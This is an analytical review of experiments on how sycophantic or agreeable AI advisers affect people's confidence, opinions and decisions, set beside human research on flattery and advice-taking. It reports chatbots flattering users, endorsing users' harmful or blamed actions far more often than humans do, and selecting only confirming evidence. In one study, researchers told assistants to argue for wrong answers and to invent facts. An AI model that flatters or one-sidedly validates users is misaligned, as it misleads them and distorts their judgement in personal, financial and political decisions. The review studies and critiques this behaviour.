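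Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, ran three experiments on how people judge advisers with and without feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which contained more and gave their confidence. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and answered again. The difficulty adjusted to each person so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

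Without feedback, people can still learn something about an adviser's accuracy from how often the adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-option question with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Someone who is right 70% of the time will therefore agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the more accurate advisers shifted people's confidence more, whether or not there was feedback.

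Agreement is no evidence of an adviser's accuracy if the adviser bases its answers on the person's own. If a person is right 70% of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time, while a flatterer would always agree. Judging advisers by how often they agree would therefore lead her to rank the flatterer above an adviser who is never wrong.

In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and agreement independently. Another 46 people met four advisers who were right either 80% or 60% of the time and who agreed with them either 80% or 60% of the time. The inaccurate but agreeable adviser agreed with participants slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have lowered their confidence a little. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often the advisers agreed with them,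 and accuracy made no detectable difference. But accurate advisers did shift participants' confidence somewhat more than inaccurate ones. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did, but participants still trusted agreeable advisers more than equally accurate ones who agreed less often.

The third experiment is closer to the case of an adviser who shares the user's prejudices. All the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed mostly when the participant was already confident, and another mostly when the participant was unsure. Without feedback, people gave their highest trust ratings to the adviser who backed their confident answers. With feedback, they gave that adviser the lowest ratings and preferred the one who supported them when they were unsure, who was also more informative. These were small experiments with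 a repetitive visual task, and trust in a dot-counting adviser may work differently from trust in an accountant.

AI advice can also raise confidence without flattery. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the second of two studies, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none. The advice was a fixed text, so it could not adapt to anyone's opinion, yet it increased participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice often failed to notice. Researchers could mistake this general boost in confidence for an effect of sycophancy if their study has no comparison group that also uses AI.

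### Choosing whom to ask

Outside the laboratory, people choose their advisers, and someone who chooses well could avoid flatterers. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments in which participants either judged dots or dated historical events. Participants got to know two virtual advisers and then chose which to consult.

When one adviser agreed with them more often than the other, people who got no feedback chose the more agreeable one 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. With feedback in the dates task, people chose the more agreeable adviser 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

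The most relevant experiments had people place events on a timeline. One adviser usually gave a year close to the right answer, and the other a year close to the participant's own guess. In the familiarisation phase, the accurate adviser reduced people's errors by almost ten years on average and the agreeable one by about a year and a half. People chose the agreeable adviser 17% of the time when they received feedback and 51% of the time when they did not. Without feedback, some people strongly preferred the agreeable adviser and others the accurate one.

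Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people without feedback to favour the agreeable adviser. They suggest that some participants may have grown suspicious of an adviser who agreed with them even when they were guessing. The result is mildly encouraging because it means people do not automatically prefer an adviser who agrees with them. However, they still chose a nearly useless adviser about half the time, even though they had a better one to compare it with.

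When people can see several answers to a personal dilemma, many want to hear the other side. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers to everyday problems, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. An adviser that appealed to the same values and recommended the favoured decision received about eight percentage points less. But the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire, so participants may not have been attached to it. The café owner's situation also differs from theirs, because she has already made up her mind and her chatbot shows her one answer at a time.

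### Flattery among people

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that employees can have reason to flatter an employer even when the employer wants the truth. In his model, a firm wants an employee to investigate a question but can't directly check how good the work is, so it pays more when the employee's report matches the manager's own impression.

Suppose a café manager is rewarded for giving an estimate close to the owner's own. He researches a street and expects 120 customers a day. If he has no idea what the owner thinks, 120 is also his best guess at her figure, so he reports it. If he has heard her say 200, he can expect a better reward for reporting something closer to 200. The reward encourages him both to do the research and to tell the owner what she already believes. The firm can weaken the reward to get more honest reports, but then he has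 less reason to do the research. Training AI on people's ratings can create a similar problem when the raters can't check the answers.

Prendergast's model explains why people flatter, but not how flattery affects the person who receives it, which Park, Westphal and Stern investigated in *Set up for a Fall* (2011). They surveyed chief executives of large American companies, and managers and directors who worked with them, about flattery and agreement with the chief executive's opinions. They then compared the answers with the chief executives' views of their own abilities and with company records.

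Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and leadership. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies performed poorly, and the poor performance was more likely to persist. Eventually this increased their risk of losing their jobs.

This study is probably the closest human parallel to the worry about agreeable AI, since it links flattery to overconfidence and then to costly decisions over a period of years. But it was not an experiment, so the flattery may not be the cause. Confident chief executives may attract flatterers, or a domineering style may produce both the flattery and the reluctance to change course. The study also suggests feedback has to be clear to be useful. These executives could see their companies' results, but poor results have many possible causes, so a flattered executive can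 blame the market.

### Learning that an AI is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to rely less on a bad AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two options and a definite right answer. The questions were hard enough that people did little better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

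The researchers told the AI assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. Each assistant agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

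The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used the question on which participants were least confident for the fifth conversation. The third, with 420 students, randomly assigned feedback and used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some groups in the third experiment received only a one-line hint from the AI. The fourth recruited 263 decision-makers online, who all received feedback and talked either to an AI or to another participant.

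| Share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
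| Experiment 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people learned to discount a bad assistant, but imperfectly. In the third experiment, 67% followed the assistant that had been helpful and 21% followed the unhelpful one. In the first experiment, where people had little confidence in their own answers, 61% still followed an assistant they knew had been wrong four times in a row.

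Without feedback, a bad record didn't make students less likely to follow the assistant. In the third experiment, 48% followed the unhelpful assistant and 38% the helpful one, a gap that could easily be chance. This experiment assigned feedback at random, so differences between groups of students can't easily explain why the record mattered only with feedback. Students followed the one-line hints less often, but the pattern was the same. With feedback, 25% followed the helpful hints and 6% the unhelpful ones, compared with 19% and 16% without it.

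People without feedback noticed that something was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 48% of the time if it did not. Yet rejecting its false arguments did not make them more wary of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

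Pescetelli and Yeung's participants told good advisers from bad ones without feedback, so the two sets of results seem to conflict. The design of the questions probably explains much of the difference. In the first four conversations, participants started out right on exactly half of the questions, so a was 0.5, and the formula for agreement then gives 50% however good or bad the adviser is. Agreement therefore couldn't help participants judge the adviser, and they had little else to judge by. A sycophantic chatbot would make matters worse, because its agreement would be misleading.

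People also relied on AI advisers more than on human ones. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human persuaded 50%. Trust in the AI generally started high and fell when feedback exposed its errors, which fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain.

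This comparison is weak evidence about professional advisers. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. A good record may have helped them less because their explanations were poor. An accountant talking about tax would probably do better. The experiment also can't show whether people without feedback are better at spotting a bad human adviser than a bad AI, because everyone in it got feedback.

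Jones and colleagues also looked at which tactics were linked to successful persuasion, and flattery had the strongest link. In conversations where the AI disagreed with the participant, its odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when it used flattery, after allowing for its other tactics. They were about 2.5 times as high when it used flattery in its first message. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion. Flattery is also not essential. GPT-5, the AI in the fourth experiment, was very persuasive even though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the model in the earlier experiments on the same questions.

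These experiments do not measure sycophancy. In the decisive conversation, the assistant always contradicted the participant because the researchers had told it to argue for a set answer. Ordinary chatbots are also right far more often than the unhelpful assistant was. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. All five conversations took place in one session, and those in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. Participants earned nothing extra for being right. People with money at stake and months of experience might be more careful, or might trust the chatbot even more.

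The experiments show that people can fail to learn from an assistant's record of errors when nobody tells them the right answers. AI users are often in this position, because they ask about things they do not know. A sycophantic assistant's errors could be even harder to notice than those in the experiments, since people have less reason to question an answer that matches their own.

### Reputation, rivals and motives

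Reputation is one thing that limits the damage human flatterers can do. If the accountant praises every plan, his clients may eventually find out by talking to one another, and the café owner can ask them before she hires him. Chatbots have reputations too, and these are in some ways better documented, since researchers test chatbots for sycophancy and publish the results. But if a chatbot fixes her spreadsheets and translates her menus well, she may also trust its advice about her partner, although its success at those tasks is little evidence that the advice is good. Companies also update their models, so the chatbot she remembers may have behaved differently from the one she uses now.

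Rival advisers are another check. The café owner can consult a second chatbot within seconds, much more easily than she could find a second accountant. This will help if the two chatbots make different mistakes. But if both tend to agree with whoever is asking, and she describes the plan to both in the same hopeful terms, the second endorsement adds very little. Human rivals often have different interests. Unlike a chatbot, a bank that lends to her or a partner with savings in the business could lose money if the shop fails, so each has a reason to look for flaws in her forecast.

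People can also discount flattery when they see a motive for it. An employee who praises the boss's plan shortly before a pay review invites suspicion, as does a consultant who recommends more consulting. A chatbot has no promotion to gain, so its praise can seem disinterested, even though its developer profits when users return and may have trained it on their approval. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people who had talked to the unhelpful assistant knew that it was unreliable but not why, rating it as about equally likely to have made honest errors and to have been told to mislead them.

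Knowing the motive would help, because someone who expects flattery can allow for it. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations does this, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have done something similar in their economic choices. But the café owner also needs to know how much to discount the chatbot's praise, which she can learn only by comparing its past praise with how things turned out. She won't be able to make that comparison in time for the lease, and she may never be able to make it for the quarrel.

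## Does one conversation with an agreeable AI make judgement worse?

Four teams have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In three sets of experiments, people who talked to an agreeable AI ended up surer of themselves than a comparison group. In the fourth, an AI that measurably favoured people's own leanings still moved them away from those leanings and made them slightly more accurate. Much of the conflict arises because the teams used different comparisons. People do worse with an agreeable AI than with a critical one or with independent evidence, but no team has shown that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

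### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied disputes like the café owner's quarrel with her partner. They first measured how often AI takes the user's side. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts. They then calculated the share of endorsements among the replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned.

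Cheng and colleagues' best-known result, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, describes a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. A table in their preprint shows that humans endorsed 39.1% of the actions in the advice requests, while the models endorsed between 77.2% and 94.3%, or about 87% on average. The gap is 48 percentage points, so the models took the user's side more than twice as often as humans did. If the 49% were a ratio, the models would have endorsed only about 60 actions for every 40 that humans endorsed.

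For the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0% by design, so a ratio can't be calculated, and the gap equals the models' rate of 51%. Stanford (2026) explains that the 49% covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together, which fits their gaps of 48 and 51 points. Scientific American reported the 49% as a ratio. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) described the models as "twice as likely" to endorse the user in the Reddit posts, but that ratio is about right for the advice requests instead.

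On average, the models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There is no human figure for comparison.

These percentages exclude answers that took no explicit stance, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and 68% of the human answers. With those answers included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The models' rate is still about twice the human rate, but the typical answer was less one-sided than the original percentages suggest. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old.

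Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. They read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour.

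| Agreeable AI compared with critical AI (7-point scales) | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In the team's analysis, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The messages are better evidence than ratings, although nobody had to send them.

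In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a human. Those participants trusted it more and rated it more highly, but agreement affected their judgement about as much as it affected the judgement of participants who thought the reply came from an AI. People may therefore be no more vulnerable to an AI's flattery than to a person's, in which case the main difference is how often they receive it. A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to participants' judgement. The lack of attention to the other person's point of view may have mattered more. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the agreeable AI's replies considered it, while the critical AI brought it up much more often.

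The agreeable AI was also fairly realistic. When the team gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the agreeable AI's than to the critical AI's.

The critical AI was less realistic, since few people would choose an adviser who starts from the view that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. The experiments also had no group without AI, so the differences in the table could come from the agreeable AI making people more self-righteous, the critical AI making them more contrite, or both. The experiments therefore don't show whether the café owner would have been more willing to apologise if she had talked to nobody.

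It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked about situations where either side could have a reasonable case, such as leaving someone out of a party. Participants who became surer they were right may have been right. For the imagined conflicts, there is at least the verdict of Reddit readers to compare against, and the effects there were larger.

### Stronger political opinions

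*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, which included a group that received no relevant advice. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. Some talked to the ordinary chatbot, some to a version instructed to validate their view, and some to a version instructed to question it. The control group chatted about cats and dogs.

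Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme in their views and 4.04 points more certain. Those who talked to the questioning chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had expected it to.

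A change of two or three points is small, and a more extreme opinion on gun control is not necessarily less accurate. How participants saw themselves is a clearer sign of distorted judgement. After talking to a validating chatbot, they were more inclined to think they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. A short chat about politics gives people almost no evidence of how their intelligence compares with other people's, so the change seems unjustified.

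The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Among chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeable version left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one. Among chatbots that supplied no facts, agreeing or disagreeing made no difference. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. Most of the effect on opinions about these issues seems to have come from one-sided information, and little from empty praise.

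Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. This suggests that people may not notice flattery, and so may not discount it.

### Letting the AI choose the examples

Batista and Griffiths used a number game to test their theory, in which a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers.

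The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a version that confirmed guesses, or 2-8-14 from one that disconfirmed them. Both sets fit the true rule, so neither version needed to give false information. Another version took its sets from a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about which examples to choose.

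| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of the people who used the default chatbot ended with the wrong answer, yet on average they had become slightly more confident. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often and became far less confident. Their doubt was mostly justified, since about 70% of them still had the wrong answer.

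A fifth version of the chatbot enthusiastically praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about examples. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. As in the political experiments, the choice of information seems to have mattered more than the praise.

Some of the differences in discovery are less certain than the table suggests. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming examples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.143). The default chatbot led to significantly fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction.

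The default and confirming versions did not differ significantly on either measure. The researchers also tested whether the discovery rates were equivalent, but the test allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points in either direction, which is generous when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. The comparison between the default chatbot and random examples was exploratory, meaning it was not one of the main predictions, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

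More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused, which could exaggerate the benefit of random examples, but probably not by enough to matter. If that 16.1% had also given no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the random group's discovery rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%. If their confidence had not changed, the group's average fall in confidence would be about 48 points instead of 57.

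The experiment's main limitation is that nobody played the game without a chatbot. When the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a similar game in 1960, people chose their own test numbers and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess. A person working without AI might do no better than one using the default chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot failed to provide useful evidence it could have given, but not that using it made anyone's judgement worse than it would have been otherwise.

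### When opposed groups moved closer together

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Conlon and Schwardmann compare AI advice with no advice across a much wider range of decisions. About 1,500 Americans each faced 10 of 30 tasks. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger, and deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. In most tasks, participants' decisions affected their pay.

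Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chats lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning, so the chatbot could agree with it.

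The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

Even so, the chats moved people away from their initial leanings. Without AI, people who leaned towards a higher number chose one about 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a lower number. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the first group chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and the second 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

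The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the effect was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). Only one task, about what people would pay for coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. At that threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results among 30 tasks.

The size of the effect is less certain. Three of the tasks offered only two choices, so anyone who changed their answer could only switch to the other one. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead used how certain people were about which option was best, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

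Convergence is not always an improvement, because slanted input would also bring opposed groups together. According to Semafor, the Financial Times' data editor argues that AI tends to steer people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. That would help only where the consensus is right. Most of the 30 tasks have no right answer, so convergence on them could reflect useful information, a shared slant or both.

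On the seven tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This favours the more encouraging explanation, at least for factual and mathematical problems. The chats also made people more confident, both on these tasks and on those without a right answer. Better answers could justify some of the extra confidence on the tasks with a right answer, but there is no way to tell whether it was justified on the others.

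The chatbot with the extra instruction was much more one-sided, with 77% of its arguments supporting the participant. People who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who had not talked to an AI. The added agreement removed nearly all of the convergence that the ordinary chatbot produced, but it did not push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and few predicted the result. While 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% expected it to push people apart, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the team found. The researchers brought up sycophancy before asking for the forecast, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Still, the answers are some evidence against the objection that nobody would have expected sycophancy to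 do harm in these tasks.

### What each team compared

Two of the four teams compared AI advice with no advice on the same subject, and their results for ordinary chatbots are compatible.

| Effect compared with no relevant advice | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to agree | Chatbot told to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions (Rathje and colleagues, first experiment) | No significant increase in extremity | More extreme by 2.68 points | Less extreme by 2.28 points |
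| Economic and social choices (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Opposed groups closer by 0.22 standard deviations | No significant change in the gap | Not tested |

Cheng and colleagues compared only the equivalents of the last two columns. If Rathje and colleagues had done the same, they would have found a gap of almost five points and might have attributed all of it to sycophancy. Comparison with the control group shows that the agreeable chatbot accounted for a little over half of the gap, and the challenging one for the rest. Nobody has measured the split for personal conflicts, where it could be quite different.

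A neutral AI that could serve as a middle ground is hard to build. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If the café owner says that her partner is being difficult and the chatbot offers tips for dealing with difficult partners, it has accepted her side of the story without praising her. Comparing an agreeable AI with a supposedly neutral one like this would therefore underestimate the effect of sycophancy.

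Comparing against a group that doesn't use AI avoids this problem. But any difference between the groups would then reflect both sycophancy and everything else a chat provides, such as information, time to think and the general boost in confidence that Colombatto and colleagues found.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If the café owner is deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all, she needs to know how people fare without one. If a company is deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot, it needs to compare versions of the chatbot. The experiments are a fairly clear warning to the company about adding more agreement. For the café owner, they are somewhat reassuring about her forecast but offer very little guidance about her quarrel.

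### Other reasons the results differ

The subject of the conversation probably matters, but the distinction between moral and practical questions does not explain the results. Conlon and Schwardmann included several moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, and found no significant difference in convergence between the moral tasks and the others. But participants had first seen these problems only minutes earlier, and the stakes were small sums of money. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people discussed conflicts from their own lives in which their conduct was in question. They may have held their views more firmly and been happier to hear that they were right.

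Chatbots also have less to offer someone describing a quarrel. A chatbot can explain how taxes work or what usually happens to new cafés, but it has only the café owner's account of what her partner said. Unless it prompts her to consider how he might see things, the conversation contains little beyond what she told it. In the economic tasks, by contrast, even a sycophantic chatbot supplied facts and counterarguments that people could use.

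Several of the experiments support this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when the chatbot stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing arguments or, in tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. The share of supporting arguments predicted the outcome better than agreement or flattery did. These are correlations within the experiment, but they fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme. They also fit the number game, where the default chatbot harmed people's judgement through the examples it chose.

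The results for the two chatbots in the economic experiment allow a rough guess at how one-sided a chatbot would have to be to do harm. Convergence was 0.22 standard deviations with the chatbot that gave 62% supporting arguments, and 0.03 with the one that gave 77%. If the trend is linear, a chatbot would begin to push people apart at about 80%, or four supporting arguments for every opposing one. Nobody has tested this, and the figure could be quite different for other subjects. But a chatbot that mentions the other person's perspective in fewer than one reply in ten may well be past that point.

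Another possible reason is that the teams measured different outcomes. Rathje and colleagues asked about opinions, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly recorded choices. A conversation can change someone's opinion without changing their choice. The café owner might sign the same lease with or without the chatbot, but be so sure of success after talking to it that she keeps no money in reserve.

This explains less of the conflict than it might seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how confident people were that the right decision was on the side they had been leaning towards. The ordinary chatbot did not push the two groups apart on this measure either. The estimated effect was a slight convergence of 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

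### What the experiments can settle

In all the experiments, more agreement left people closer to the view they started with, or surer of it, other things being equal. This was true of personal conflicts, political opinions and economic choices. In the number game, people who saw confirming examples ended up 30 points more confident than those who saw disconfirming ones. A developer who makes a chatbot more sycophantic should expect users' judgement to change, even after a single conversation.

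The data also suggest that talking to a sycophantic AI does not always make judgement worse. Across 30 varied tasks, an ordinary chatbot with a measurable bias towards its users' leanings did not polarise people on average, and it helped them with problems that had a right answer. In politics, the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were. Neither result rules out harm to particular people or on particular subjects.

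A chatbot told to agree with people made their political opinions more extreme than no advice did in one study, but had no such effect on economic choices in another. The teams used different instructions, subjects and measures, so we can't tell from the existing results which of these differences explains the conflict. An experiment could give the same chatbot to people with long-held opinions and people with newly formed ones, and measure their choices and confidence.

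The other question is whether ordinary AI makes people more self-righteous in personal conflicts. Researchers could answer this by adding two groups to Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, one that talks to an unmodified chatbot and one that writes about the conflict without AI, and by collecting ratings from everyone before and after. They could also recruit both people in a dispute and give the chatbot both accounts, to test whether the problem is a lack of information. If the chatbot's agreement still made each person surer of being right, missing information would not be the whole explanation.

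To study part of this question, researchers described by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy plan to vary how sycophantic an AI is and measure how far people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are. They allow that sycophancy may sometimes help, for example by making it easier to correct a misconception. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar benefit in their data and found no sign that extra supporting arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones.

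## Do the effects build up over repeated use?

One conversation with an agreeable AI can make someone slightly more certain of a view they already held, but few researchers have followed people long enough to learn whether further conversations add to this effect. In experiments with simple visual tasks, people's errors of judgement grew as they repeatedly interacted with a biased AI. In a three-week trial of sycophantic AI, people felt increasingly understood by the AI but did not become more certain of their views.

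### Levels and slopes

Suppose the café owner's first chat raises her confidence in the new shop from 60% to 65%. If she is still at 65% after twelve chats, the chatbot has caused a level shift, a one-time change that lasts. If each later chat adds another point, so that she reaches 76% by the twelfth, there is also a slope, and only a slope shows that the effects build up.

A survey before the first chat and another after the last can't tell the two apart, because all 16 points could have come from the first chat. Researchers need several measurements along the way, as well as a comparison group. A simple statistical model for such a study is:

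outcome = a + b × S + c × t + d × S × t

Here S is 1 for people with a sycophantic AI and 0 for the comparison group, and t is the number of sessions since the first. b is the gap between the groups at the first session, c is the change per session shared by both groups, and d is how much the gap widens with each session. The effects build up if d is greater than zero.

How much the effects build up depends largely on how long each one lasts. If every chat adds 2 points of overconfidence, and a fixed share k of the total survives until the next chat, then the total after n chats is 2 × (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k), or 2n if nothing fades.

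| Share surviving until the next chat | After 1 chat | After 4 chats | After 12 chats | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 20 |
| All | 2 | 8 | 24 | No limit |

Real effects may not follow this pattern. Confidence can level off as people approach certainty, or each gain could make the next one larger, as in some of the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. But the table shows that the same small effect could be trivial or serious depending on how quickly it fades. It also shows that if half the effect fades between chats, nearly all the growth is over after four chats, so a researcher who first measures it then will see a nearly constant effect and miss the growth.

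People may also change how they treat advice as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers people who develop automation bias, start ignoring the algorithm because of alert fatigue, or learn when to trust it. Even simple versions of these changes can distort the results of an experiment that randomly gives people help with some decisions but not others, because earlier help may affect later decisions made without it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic choices assigned AI to individual tasks in this way. If a chat about one task made people more confident in the next, their comparison could have missed that effect.

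### Three weeks of personal advice

The main evidence on repeated sycophancy is a trial that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran in early 2026 for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. People with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, and about 84% completed all 12.

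Participants chose what to discuss from 16 prompts about possibly unwise things a person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval could do real harm in these situations, so any effects of sycophancy had a good chance of appearing in the trial.

All three AIs ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old at the time of the trial. The sycophantic one had instructions to agree with users and support their views. The neutral one drafted each reply, then revised it to remove validating language. The team reset the chat history after every conversation, so the AIs had no memory of earlier ones. People without an AI only filled in surveys at the start and end, so the main comparison is between the sycophantic AI and the neutral one.

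| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Pattern over the three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the AI | Weaker by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | Early difference that persisted |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher | Rose in both groups, faster with the sycophantic AI |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | Average for the whole period |
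| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference | Flat or slightly falling |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | Surveys only before and after |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | Surveys only before and after |

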